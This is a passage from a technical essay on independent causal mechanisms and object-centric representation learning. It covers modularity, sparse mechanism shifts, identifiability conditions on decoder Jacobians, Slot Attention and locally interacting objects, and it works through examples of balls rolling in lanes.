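| Identical balls in separate lanes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Balls that collide | Yes | Yes, if the collision counts as one mechanism | No |
| Clocks of different makes, set by one signal | No | Yes | No |
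| Lanes cut into one tilting board | No | No | Yes |

Suppose two identical balls, A and B, never meet, and we can sand one without affecting the other. Anyone who has learned how often A sticks also knows how often B does, so the statistical version of independence fails. Janzing and Schölkopf explain such cases by postulating a further causal link. If the same complex rule governs two things, something must explain the match, and here it is that both balls came from one factory. They add that independence is relative to background knowledge. Two unrelated people have very similar DNA, but most of the similarity disappears once we take as given that both are human. In the same way, the two balls' rules are independent for someone who already has the factory's specification.

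A learner usually lacks the specification, so it benefits when statistical independence fails. Because both balls follow the same rule, it needs only one table for both. Lange and Kording give the example of a person in a dim, unfamiliar room who finds a push button instead of a switch and guesses that it works the lights. They cite evidence that sharing causal properties among similar things speeds up learning. A learner that took the statistical version of independence literally would give up this advantage.

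If we take away the wall, the balls can hit each other. If they have equal mass and rebound perfectly, they exchange velocities, so A's next state depends on B's and non-interaction fails. The law of the collision is still autonomous. We can change how we launch the balls without changing the law, and we can change the law, by wrapping the balls in felt, without changing how we launch them. But we can't treat A's rebound and B's rebound as two separate mechanisms, because felt on A changes both. Lange and Kording use billiard balls to make the related point that whether A launches B or B stops A depends on the observer's frame of reference, and that an accurate causal diagram, with the positions and velocities of both balls at every step, is cumbersome.

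Two clocks set at noon by the same radio signal will agree all afternoon, but stopping one leaves the other running. Only their starting times connect them, as with the balls on the oiled lanes. We would question whether their mechanisms are independent only if the clocks also gained and lost time in the same irregular pattern. A shared starting time would not explain that, so we would look for a shared design.

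### Machines that do not come apart

In the last case, both lanes are grooves in a single board, and the board's tilt alone determines how likely each ball is to roll. Given the tilt, the balls move independently, so they satisfy the definition of non-interaction, but steepening lane A also steepens lane B.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that many real systems are like this. As Lange and Kording summarise the objection, people can divide a system into intuitive, useful components even when no physically possible intervention targets just one of them. Cartwright's example is a carburettor, in which several of the laws for the flow of air and fuel depend on the shape of one chamber. An engineer who alters the chamber to change one law changes the others too.

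The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, whose account of modularity Cartwright was attacking, hold that a cause is something one could in principle use to manipulate its effect. On their view, two equations describe distinct mechanisms only if it is possible, even if not practical, to interfere with one and leave the other intact. Otherwise, the equations describe a single mechanism twice, and one should redraw the model, for example by making the tilt of the board a variable with arrows to both lanes.

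This reply defends the principle by making it part of the definition of "mechanism". That is reasonable, but it makes the principle a weaker reason to expect separable parts. Distinct mechanisms can change separately by definition, but the components that an engineer or a network identifies may not be distinct mechanisms, and Cartwright's objection is about those components.

### Networks that compete for mechanisms

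A learner that doesn't know the mechanisms might still find them, if different mechanisms are hard for a single network to learn together. Suppose the camera above the table sometimes shifts the picture, sometimes swaps light and dark, and sometimes adds speckle. Each fault acts the same way whatever the balls are doing, so a module that repairs one of them should work on any picture.

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. They used ten transformations: shifts by four pixels in eight directions, an inversion of contrast, and added noise. They transformed half of the images, choosing one transformation at random each time, and kept the other half clean. The networks were never told which transformation an image had undergone, or what it had looked like before. Ten small networks, the experts,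 then competed for the transformed images as follows:

1. Before the competition, every expert learns to copy its input unchanged, so that all start level.
2. Every expert receives the same transformed digit and produces its own version of it.
3. A further network, the discriminator, scores each version by how much it resembles a clean digit.
4. The expert with the highest score wins the digit. Training adjusts that expert alone, so that it would score even higher next time.
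5. The discriminator then trains on clean digits as genuine and on the output of all the experts as fake.

An expert that happens to be slightly better than the others at removing noise wins the noisy digits, trains on them and improves further. According to Parascandolo and colleagues, the experts specialise because the tasks contain no information about each other, so getting better at one task does not make an expert better at the rest.

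In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert learned two and another learned none, so the group still covered all ten. A separate network trained on clean digits recognised about 99 percent of clean digits but 40 percent of transformed ones. Once the experts had repaired the transformed digits, it recognised nearly as many of them as of the clean ones. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, on which they had not been trained. Applying three experts in turn could undo three transformations at once, though the researchers chose which experts to apply.

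Parascandolo and colleagues compared their experts with single networks trained on the same task. None of these networks learned to undo more than one transformation, even though the largest had about twice as many parameters as the ten experts together. The paper does not rule out that careful tuning would have helped. Their own method was also delicate. When they skipped the copying stage, only one run in ten worked reasonably well, because a single expert could win several tasks early on and the others never caught up.

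The number of experts also mattered. With 16, six won nothing and could be removed. With only six, the recognition rate stayed at or below 72 percent, and one expert handled the shifts to the left, up-left and down-left. This grouping makes sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the official explanation, which relies on the mechanisms being independent. Eight of the ten transformations are the same operation in different directions, so once one is described, the others take very little to describe. By Janzing and Schölkopf's definition, they are therefore not independent. Competition seems to require only that the tasks conflict when one small network tries to do several of them. It also helped that each image had exactly one transformation, which would not be true of a film of a real scene.

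### Do separate mechanisms speed up adaptation?

The principle is appealing in practice because a model made of mechanisms should adapt quickly when the world changes. This requires a further assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that when data change, usually only a few of the underlying mechanisms have changed. The principle doesn't imply this, because mechanisms that can change one at a time may still tend to change together.

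If the hypothesis is true, a learner with separate tables has to relearn only ten rows when someone replaces the ball in lane A with a heavier one, while a learner with a joint table has to relearn all 100. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal models. Separate tables reduce relearning much less on a humid day, when both balls stick more often.

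*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses sparse changes to help infer which variables cause which, but stresses that the hypothesis is not a fact and is hard to verify. How sparse the changes are depends on the level of description. At the level of physical laws, no mechanism ever changes, but in a crude model with many unmeasured causes, every mechanism may change at once.

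Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, compared a causal model and a reverse model of one cause and one effect, each with N possible values. They trained both models on plenty of data, changed the probabilities of the cause, and let the models adapt to new examples one at a time. The causal model has to change N − 1 parameters and the reverse model N² − 1, which is 9 against 99 when N = 10.

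Across 10,000 simulated changes, the causal model adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models performed equally well. Bengio and colleagues then used the speed of adaptation as a training signal for finding which variable is the cause. They noted that the advantage would be smaller if the mechanism changed instead of the cause. By the same count, there would be almost no advantage, since 90 numbers would have to change in the causal model and 99 in the reverse one.

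*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) shows that the standard guarantees for this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not how many have to change. It proves that when the cause changes, the squared distance is at least N times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model. When the effect changes, the reverse model can have the smaller distance.

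The brake shows how this can happen. We can measure distance on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which fits the way these models store probabilities. When the new operator takes over, the squared distance is 1.9 for the causal model and 4.4 for the reverse one. Suppose instead that the first operator stays and a mechanic fits a motor that moves the ball with probability 0.9 whether the brake is on or off. Only the lane has changed, and two numbers must change in the causal model and three in the reverse one. But the squared distance is now 13.5 for the causal model and 8.7 for the reverse one.

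In simulations with 20 possible values, Le Priol and colleagues found the same pattern. With evenly drawn random probabilities, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. When both kinds of change were equally common, the causal model was still faster on average. With sparser probabilities, chosen so that the causal direction could not be inferred from the data alone, the causal model's advantage was slight after changes to the cause and absent after changes to the effect. Adaptation speed is therefore an unreliable test of causal direction, since the causal model is not always the fastest to adapt. In *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022) instead measured how well each model predicts the new data before adapting, and needed between 1.9 and 11 times fewer samples.

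*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) provides the most useful comparison for deciding whether to model things separately. It includes monolithic models, models with separate parts, and models whose separate parts follow the true causal graph. In every setting, the models with separate parts adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, which tended to overfit when they had few new examples. Following the true graph made adaptation only slightly faster, so most of the benefit came from having separate parts at all.

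Even when a system is built from separate modules, training may make them depend on one another. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, extend Janzing and Schölkopf's definition to systems that learn. They show that modules stay independent during learning only if the feedback that adjusts one is independent of the feedback that adjusts the others. Some common methods of learning by trial and reward meet this condition, at least when no decision recurs in a sequence, but policy-gradient methods do not. In a small test, they trained a system on a sequence of three decisions and then changed which final decision was right. A method that meets the condition adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as a standard policy-gradient method, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast.

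### Do causal predictors carry over to new domains?

These experiments mostly use small, artificial systems whose mechanisms the researchers know. On real data, researchers usually apply the principle by predicting an outcome only from its causes, because the rule that links causes to outcome should stay the same across hospitals or regions.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health and employment. In every task, predictors that used all the available features were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in new ones. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, cite this study among others when they say that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the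 available data are usually not enough to identify which features have a stable relation to the outcome, and that even when they are, those features may predict the outcome poorly.

The lane illustrates the second reason. Suppose we want to know whether the brake is on, and can see only whether the ball rolls. A strictly causal predictor would ignore the rolling because it is an effect of the brake. But the guess "the brake is on if the ball stays" is right 80 percent of the time for every operator, however often that operator brakes, because its accuracy depends on the lane, which hasn't changed. Ignoring the observation would not make the predictions more stable, and for the first operator it would cut accuracy from 80 percent to 50.

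Another possible explanation is that the features in most real tabular datasets are causes of the outcome, so ordinary methods use causes without being designed to. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this with artificial data, varying how many of 50 features were causes of the outcome and how many were effects. Ordinary methods still performed well when some of the features were effects, though no method was best in every setting.

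Kostin and colleagues also worked out when causal knowledge should help. Their learner has plenty of data from an old domain, a few labelled examples from a new one, and a shortlist of feature sets that might have a stable relation to the outcome. It can identify the best set only if the others are worse by a large enough margin in the new domain. The necessary margin is inversely proportional to the number of new examples, and below it no algorithm can reliably gain from the shortlist. Above it, the learner can need far fewer new examples. With 20 features and a target error of 0.01, the number falls from the order of 2,000 to the order of 20, ignoring constants. In the linear models they study, big changes between domains produce big margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new domain is very different from the old one.

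Some recent results on real data favour causal structure. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs new input features for a predictor, guided by a rough estimate of what causes what. When the researchers disturbed the inputs in ways that left the mechanisms intact, its accuracy fell about a third to a quarter as much as that of the strongest competitors. That test favours a causal method by design. The more informative test used Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from US census data, where nobody controlled what changed. When moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, the system kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of its original performance. In two of the three moves, a leading competitor that builds features from correlations did worse than a predictor with no constructed features. *CAFE* treats causal structure as a soft guide and does not discard every feature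 that isn't a cause, which may be why it avoids the losses that Nastl and Hardt found.

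## Recovering separate objects from raw observations

The savings described so far are available only to a learner that already has the position of each ball. A camera supplies only pixels, so the learner has to work out from them that the scene contains two balls. Identifiability is the guarantee that it can recover the true factors from its observations, up to harmless relabelling, such as putting ball A in the second slot or measuring A's position from the other end of the lane. Mixing information about both balls in one slot is not harmless.

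The theorems on this subject use derivatives, so from here on a ball can be anywhere along its lane, not just at the ten marked positions.

### Why statistical independence is not enough

If the two balls roll independently, we can look for two statistically independent numbers that describe each picture, a method called independent component analysis. It works when every observed value is a weighted sum of the factors and at most one factor has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Pixel values are not weighted sums of the balls' positions, since a ball that crosses a pixel first brightens it and then darkens it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone does not determine the factors when the mixing is nonlinear, and Locatello and colleagues made the same point in 2019 about neural networks trained without labels.

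Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe two ways to construct wrong answers that pass the test of independence. One uses a rotation. It first gives each ball a percentile, so that a ball at 90 is further along its lane than in 90 percent of pictures. It then converts each percentile into the matching value on a standard bell curve, where 90 becomes 1.28 and 50 becomes 0. Plotted on a plane, the pairs of values form a round cloud, so rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. The last step converts the rotated values back into percentiles. With A at 90 and B at 50, the new pair is 82 and 82. If B moves up to 90, both values change, to 50 and 97.

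The new numbers are as independent as the old ones and have the same distribution. A decoder that begins by reversing the rotation produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner can't detect the error from any number of still pictures. But when B moves, both new numbers change, so a learner that used them would lose the separate transition rules.

The other recipe produces independent numbers even if the original factors were dependent. Suppose two light sensors each respond to both balls. The first number is the percentile of the first sensor's reading. The second is the percentile of the second sensor's reading among cases with the same first reading. These numbers are always independent, because the second is ranked only within its own group of cases. But the first number is just the first sensor's reading on a new scale, so it still depends on both balls.

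*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make the factors behind an image recoverable. Researchers can assume more about how the factors vary, usually with the help of extra information such as time stamps, a second view of the same scene, or a record of which lane someone braked in. Or they can assume something about how the factors act on the image. The second approach suits objects better because objects are often correlated. For example, a coffee cup makes it more likely that there is also a table, although the two are separate objects (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*).

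### The Jacobian of a small picture

The Jacobian is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each factor. Suppose the camera has only six pixels, three over each lane, centred on positions one, two and three. A pixel's brightness is 1 when the ball is at its centre and falls linearly to 0 when the ball is one position away. Ball A is at 1.5 and ball B is at 2.25.

| Pixel | Brightness | Change with A | Change with B | Change with the sum | Change with the difference |
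|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The columns for A and B are the Jacobian for the true factors. If ball A rolls forward by 0.1, pixel A1 dims by 0.1 and A2 brightens by 0.1. The last two columns are the Jacobian for a learner that describes the scene by the sum of the balls' positions and their difference (A minus B). Raising the sum by one while keeping the difference fixed moves each ball forward by half a position, so four pixels change. Each Jacobian describes only one scene. Once A has rolled to 2.5, the non-zero entries in its column are in rows A2 and A3.

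The conditions that researchers have proposed are all ways of telling the columns for A and B from columns like the last two.

### Influences at right angles

Gresele and colleagues apply the principle of independent causal mechanisms to the columns of the Jacobian. In their example, several microphones record several people talking at a party. Each speaker's effect on the recordings depends on where that person stands, and nobody has arranged the speakers' positions to match each other. Their method, independent mechanism analysis, expresses this by requiring the columns to be orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two columns' corresponding entries sum to zero. They justify this requirement by noting that two directions chosen at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal.

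As a formula, for a Jacobian J with as many rows as columns,

log |det J| = log ‖column 1‖ + … + log ‖column n‖.

The left side is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns span, and the right side is the log volume of an upright box with the same edge lengths. The right side minus the left is never negative and measures how badly a candidate violates the condition. With columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the slanted box has area 1 and the upright box has area √2, so the violation is ln √2 ≈ 0.35.

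Gresele and colleagues prove that the percentile-ranking recipe violates the condition whenever the observations are dependent, and that the rotation recipe violates it when the true mixing preserves angles, except for some special rotations. They do not prove that every wrong answer violates it. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, extend the approach to data with more observed values than factors, such as pictures.

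In the small picture, the columns for A and B are orthogonal, but so are the columns for the sum and the difference (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0), so orthogonality alone cannot distinguish the two descriptions. The method also requires the factors to be statistically independent. This rules out the sum and difference if each ball is equally likely to be anywhere, because the sum can reach its maximum only when the difference is zero. If the positions instead followed bell curves of equal width, the sum and difference would also be independent, and both descriptions would meet the method's requirements. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) makes the general point that, without assumptions about how the factors are distributed, orthogonality can at best recover the factors up to weighted sums of them.

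### Disjoint pixels, and objects that do not split

Brady and colleagues' 2023 paper requires that no pixel respond to more than one object. This condition is stricter, but it does not need statistical independence. The columns for A and B meet it because no row has a non-zero entry in both, while the sum and difference fail it in four rows. The pixels belonging to each object may differ from one picture to the next, so the objects can move.

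This condition alone is not sufficient. Suppose the table has four lanes and the model has two slots that each hold two numbers. Putting A and B in one slot and C and D in the other keeps the pixels disjoint, but so does pairing A with C and B with D, and the pictures give no reason to prefer either pairing. The theorem therefore also needs each true object to be irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split into parts that could vary independently.

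The definition uses rank, the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. An object is irreducible if, however its pixels are divided into two groups, the ranks of the groups add up to more than the rank of the whole. Pixels A1 and A2 each have rank 1, and together they still have rank 1 because the change in one determines the change in the other, so they belong to one object. Lanes A and B together would form a reducible object, because each lane has rank 1 and their combined rank is 2, the sum of their separate ranks.

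The theorem has these conditions:

1. A smooth function with a smooth inverse turns the factors into the picture, so different scenes never look the same.
2. Each pixel responds to the factors of at most one object.
3. Every object is irreducible.
4. Every combination of factor values can occur, though some may be much more likely than others.
5. The learner's encoder is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and its slots have as many numbers as the true objects have factors.
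6. In the learner's decoder, which reverses the encoder, each pixel responds to at most one slot.

If all six hold, each learned slot is an invertible function of the factors of exactly one object.

The proof relies on each slot's limited capacity. Suppose one learned slot affects pixels of both balls. Each ball has one factor and the slot holds one number, so the slot can't encode both balls completely. The other slot must then hold some of the information needed to draw those pixels, so some pixel depends on two slots, which condition 6 forbids. For objects with several factors, the proof also needs irreducibility, because otherwise slots could swap separable halves of objects without exceeding their capacity.

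Condition 4 allows the cup and the table, or the computer and the desk in the slides for *Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement*. It does not allow the oiled lanes, where the balls always stay level with each other. Only one number changes in that film, so it gives no evidence that there are two balls. Lachapelle and colleagues relax the condition considerably but still exclude this case.

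### Allowing objects to share pixels

The additive decoders that Lachapelle and colleagues study draw one picture per object and add the pictures together. Two glowing balls, A and B, may light the same pixel, as long as A's position does not change how the pixel responds to B's position. This means the mixed second derivative of each pixel's value with respect to the two positions must be zero.

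A weaker condition excludes fewer wrong answers, as the six-pixel camera shows. Near the present scene, the brightness of pixel A1 is 2 minus A's position, which is also 2 minus half the sum minus half the difference. The picture is therefore additive in the sum and difference too, because brightness changes linearly with position. If brightness followed a curve, its formula would contain terms such as the square of A's position. Rewriting that square in terms of the sum and difference gives a multiple of (sum + difference)², which contains their product and so is not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the decoder to be "sufficiently nonlinear", and they checked numerically that pictures of smooth balls moving up and down meet this requirement. To extend the guarantee from small neighbourhoods to all training scenes, they also require that any training scene can be changed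 gradually into any other without leaving the training set.

Their experiments used 64 × 64 pixel colour pictures of two balls. They scored an additive decoder and an unrestricted one on how well the learned numbers matched the balls' true positions, with 100 being perfect. When the balls moved only up and down, the additive decoder scored 91.5 and the unrestricted one 70.6. When the balls could move in any direction, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9, and when their positions were also correlated, 99.9 and 78.1. Both decoders reproduced the pictures with very little error, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference.

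Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, look for a general principle behind these results. They propose that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. A car can move without rearranging the street, but the front half of a car can't move without the back half. They grade interactions by order:

- At order 0, two objects never affect the same pixel.
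- At order 1, their effects on a pixel add up.
- At order 2, one object may also change how a pixel responds to the other, but only at a constant rate, as in a term like A × B.

Their theorem covers pictures in which different objects interact only up to some order and each object is held together by interactions of the next order up, which is another form of irreducibility. Order 0 recovers the disjoint-pixel result, and order 1 recovers essentially the additive one. They prove the theorem up to order 2 and conjecture that it holds for higher orders.

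They also turned the principle into a training method, which penalises the decoder when several slots contribute to one pixel and penalises slots for storing more information than necessary. They tested it on CLEVR6, computer-generated pictures of two to six objects with shadows and reflections. A score for how much each pixel depends on a single slot rose from 54.8 without the penalties to 83.8 with them. An existing design that draws each slot separately scored higher, at 95.3, but it could not draw the reflections, since a model that separates objects perfectly cannot draw scenes like these correctly.

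### Four types of mechanistic independence

Matthes and colleagues put these results into one framework. They define whether two objects are independent by how the objects affect the picture, not by how often their states occur together. They call this mechanistic independence and distinguish four types.

| Type | Condition on the objects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| D (disjoint) | No pixel responds to more than one object | Any shadow, reflection, transparency or partial occlusion |
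| M (mutual non-inclusion) | Objects may share pixels, but no factor's pixels contain all those of another object's factor | An object visible only as a reflection in another |
| S (sparsity gap) | The Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries when its columns are the true factors | Objects with one factor each: possible only if they share more than half of their pixels |
| Hₙ (higher order) | Derivatives of order n that mix two objects are zero | For H₂, generally shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |

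Type D is Brady and colleagues' 2023 condition, and H₂ is the additive condition. Type D implies all the other conditions. The small picture shows the sparsity gap. Its Jacobian has four non-zero entries for the true positions, eight for their sum and difference, and at least six for any representation that mixes the two balls.

Each type has its own version of irreducibility, but the proofs all use the same argument. If a true object were spread over two learned slots, the slots' independence would split the object into independent parts, which irreducibility rules out. Type H also requires a sufficiently nonlinear decoder, much as in Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem. Type M also requires that the learned Jacobian have no more non-zero entries than the true one, and that effects not cancel by coincidence.

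In this framework, the more two objects can interfere with each other's pixels, the more tightly connected the parts of each object must be for the proof to work. The types that allow more interference are also harder to use. Searching directly for the sparsest Jacobian of a large network is infeasible, so Matthes and colleagues instead penalised pixels that respond to several slots. On artificial data, this worked when the objects shared few of the observed values. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

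### Shadows, hidden balls and identical balls

If we lower the wall and film from the side, ball A can roll in front of ball B. A pixel in the middle of A depends only on A, but a pixel on A's edge shows some of each ball, so type D fails at the border. Additivity fails as well, because A's position decides how much of B the pixel shows. Type M can still hold, since each ball still has pixels of its own. When A covers B completely, the picture contains no information about where B is, so no condition on the decoder can recover B's position. The learner would have to use earlier frames.

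A shadow multiplies the brightness of whatever it falls on. If A's shadow halves the light on B, the brightness of B's pixels is the product of a factor that depends on B and one that depends on A. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that taking logarithms makes a purely multiplicative image additive. In a real scene, however, shadows multiply while overlapping lights add, and no single transformation makes both additive. Semi-transparent objects satisfy H₂ only if their colours add exactly and nothing bends the light.

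Identical balls cause a different problem. If they share one lane, swapping them leaves the picture unchanged, so condition 1 of the disjoint-pixel theorem fails. Matthes and colleagues' theorems still apply, because they require only that small changes in the scene be visible. But an encoder faces a practical difficulty. If two identical balls on an open table circle each other for half a turn, the final picture is the same as the first, yet each slot, if it followed its ball smoothly, now holds the position where the other ball started. An encoder that always gives the same output for the same picture must therefore jump somewhere along the way.

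### Slot Attention

The theorems describe what a successful model looks like, but most of them give no efficient way to train one on large pictures. Checking the disjoint-pixel condition directly means computing Jacobians throughout training, which is too slow for big networks. Most systems that divide pictures into objects use an earlier method, Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It works as follows:

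1. An encoder network turns the picture into a list of features, each a vector that describes one small region.
2. The method draws a fixed number of slots at random from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread come from training.
3. It scores every pairing of a feature and a slot. Learned linear maps turn each feature into a "key" and each slot into a "query", both with D entries. The score is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by √D.
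4. For each feature, it converts the scores into shares that add up to one across the slots, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks.
5. For each slot, it computes an average of the features (after a further linear map), weighted by that slot's shares.
6. A small network combines this average with the slot's old value to produce a new one. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat several times.
7. A decoder draws a picture from each slot, together with a mask that sets the slot's weight at each pixel, and combines the pictures.

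Training adjusts all these parts to reduce the squared difference between the combined picture and the original, without labels for where the objects are.

Suppose a feature on ball A scores 2 with slot one and 0 with slot two. Its shares are e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. If a feature on ball B has the opposite scores, slot one's average is 88 percent A and 12 percent B. That tends to make slot one more like A, so in the next round it scores higher with A's feature and lower with B's. The random start in step 2, which *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) also describes, is necessary because two slots that started with identical values would receive identical shares in every round and never separate.

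The slots share one format, and any slot can hold any object. This lets the system handle scenes it has not seen arranged in that order, but ball A may be in slot one for one picture and slot two for the next. This matters when a model has to predict slots over time.

Slot Attention does not exactly meet the conditions of the theorems. The masks in step 7 add up to one at each pixel, so each slot's weight depends on all the other slots. Lachapelle and colleagues note that such decoders are not additive, and offer their result as an approximation for them. Practical slots are also larger than the theorem for disjoint pixels allows. In 2023 Brady and colleagues trained Slot Attention and two other designs on pictures of two to four simple shapes with five factors each, using slots of 16 numbers. Models with lower reconstruction error and less sharing of pixels generally recovered the objects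 better, as the theory predicts. But the slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoder apparently ignored. A system can therefore divide a picture neatly into objects while its slots remain partly mixed, so a predictor that receives only slot one may still have access to B's position.

Reconstructing pixels does not work well enough on photographs. According to *FORLA* (2025), recent systems that apply Slot Attention to photographs all start from a large pretrained network and reconstruct its features. To cover these systems, the theorems would have to hold for features instead of pixels, but a feature computed from the whole image can easily respond to several objects at once.

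### What counts as one object

Irreducibility in effect defines an object, and the definition often agrees with common sense. Two balls joined by a rigid rod are described by a single position, so they count as one object, as they did for the infants in Spelke's experiments. But what counts as an object depends on what varies in the data. If a cabinet with two drawers moves between pictures, the pixels of both drawers depend on the cabinet's position, and the rank test treats the cabinet and drawers as one object. If the cabinet is in the same place in every picture, only the drawers change, each changes its own pixels, and the test divides the cabinet into two objects.

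*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for learned systems. A chair may be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or many small surfaces. Training a system only to reconstruct pictures doesn't favour any of these divisions. The result depends partly on the number of slots, which an engineer usually chooses. On everyday photographs, one system scored 39.9 for agreement with the objects people had marked when it had seven slots, and 20.3 when it had 35.

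Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also built two versions of Slot Attention with separate levels for objects and parts. One finds objects first and then looks for parts inside each, and the other finds parts first and then groups them into objects. They tested both on photographs in which people had marked objects and their parts, and counted a part as found if the system's region overlapped it by at least half. The two versions found 2.2 and 1.7 percent of the parts. When a version matched both a part and the object it belonged to, it nearly always connected the two correctly (96 and 98 percent of the time), but this happened for less than one percent of all parts. Two levels of slots are easy to build, but adding them does not make the levels correspond to what people call objects and parts. The researchers expect motion, language and physical interaction to help, since these provide evidence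 about units that a still picture lacks.

The theorems also depend on a choice of how to group factors into objects. Lachapelle and colleagues take this grouping as given and leave open whether a system could learn it. A finer grouping gives a stronger guarantee, because the learner recovers smaller units, but it applies to fewer kinds of image, because more of the factors must act additively.

### Drawing combinations that were never filmed

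If a decoder is additive, it can draw scenes that never occurred in training. Suppose the film shows ball A far along its lane only while B is near the start, and the other way round, so that both are never far along together. Writing far and near for the two positions, additivity gives

picture(A far, B far) = picture(A far, B near) + picture(A near, B far) − picture(A near, B near).

All three pictures on the right are in the film. Lachapelle and colleagues prove the general version, called Cartesian-product extrapolation. Under the conditions of their identifiability theorem, the learned decoder agrees with the true one on every combination of states that the objects have shown individually, even if those states never appeared together.

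One experiment used images of two balls that moved up and down, and left out of training every image in which both balls were in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw both balls high, but the unrestricted decoder could not. On the omitted scenes, the additive decoder scored 89.5 for matching the true positions and the unrestricted decoder scored 73.7. The theorem does not guarantee that a new combination makes sense. If two balls share a lane, the decoder will draw them in the same place as readily as in different places.

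Recovering the objects does not ensure that a decoder generalises to new combinations of them unless its form is also restricted. Without a restriction, a decoder with separate slots for A and B may draw every training scene correctly yet produce arbitrary output for a new combination. Additivity is one such restriction. *Interaction Asymmetry* proves that limiting interactions to at most order 2 is also enough, because the remaining cross terms are then simple polynomials, and a learner can determine a polynomial everywhere from its values in a small region. According to its review of earlier work, Wiedemer and colleagues showed that the disjoint-pixel conditions also allow generalisation to new combinations.

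These results concern drawing pictures from positions, but a learner that predicts the balls from film must recover positions from pictures. Lachapelle and colleagues analyse only the decoder. Their encoder was never trained on a picture with both balls high, and fitting the training pictures perfectly does not determine its output for a new one. It still did fairly well in their experiment, but the pictures were simple. Brady and colleagues state in 2024 that a model must also stay invertible and keep its interactions limited on new combinations, and they leave the question of how to train for this to later work. An engineer could use the decoder to draw the missing combinations and train the encoder on those pictures, since their positions are known. This would work only as well as the decoder draws, and the theorems guarantee correct drawings for additive scenes and slightly more complex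 ones, but not for photographs with shadows, reflections and objects that hide each other.

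## Objects that interact some of the time

Suppose we cut a door in the wall between the two lanes, level with position five. The balls roll as before unless both are at five, in which case they touch through the doorway and exactly one of them rolls on, each with probability 0.5. Non-interaction now fails for the table as a whole, but it fails in only one of the 100 states. In the other 99, the probability of the next scene is still a product of one term for each ball.

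Two objects are locally non-interacting in a region of the state space if the product equation holds for every present state in that region. The equation does not hold at the door, where each ball rolls with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities would give each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, but the balls cannot both roll or both stay.

A learner with two separate tables and one joint row for the door needs 279 free numbers (180 for the tables and 99 for the row), compared with 9,900 for the full joint table. A learner with only the separate tables will estimate the probability that A rolls from five as about 0.77, since B is elsewhere nine times out of ten (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). This estimate is too low when B is elsewhere and too high when B is at the door.

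Using separate rules harms long forecasts more than short ones. When both balls are at four, separate rules predict the next second correctly, but they give a probability of 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 that both balls will be at six after two seconds. The true probability is zero, because the balls would have to pass the door together. A collision can upset a one-second forecast from one state, a two-second forecast from four states and a t-second forecast from t² states, so it can upset a ten-second forecast from any starting state.

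Herbert Simon described a related idea in his 1962 essay on the architecture of complex systems. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take far longer to even out. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through an aggregate, their average temperature, and not on the temperature of each cubicle. The figure of 0.77 is also an aggregate. It is wrong for any particular second at the door, but it gives roughly the right time for A to complete a lap.

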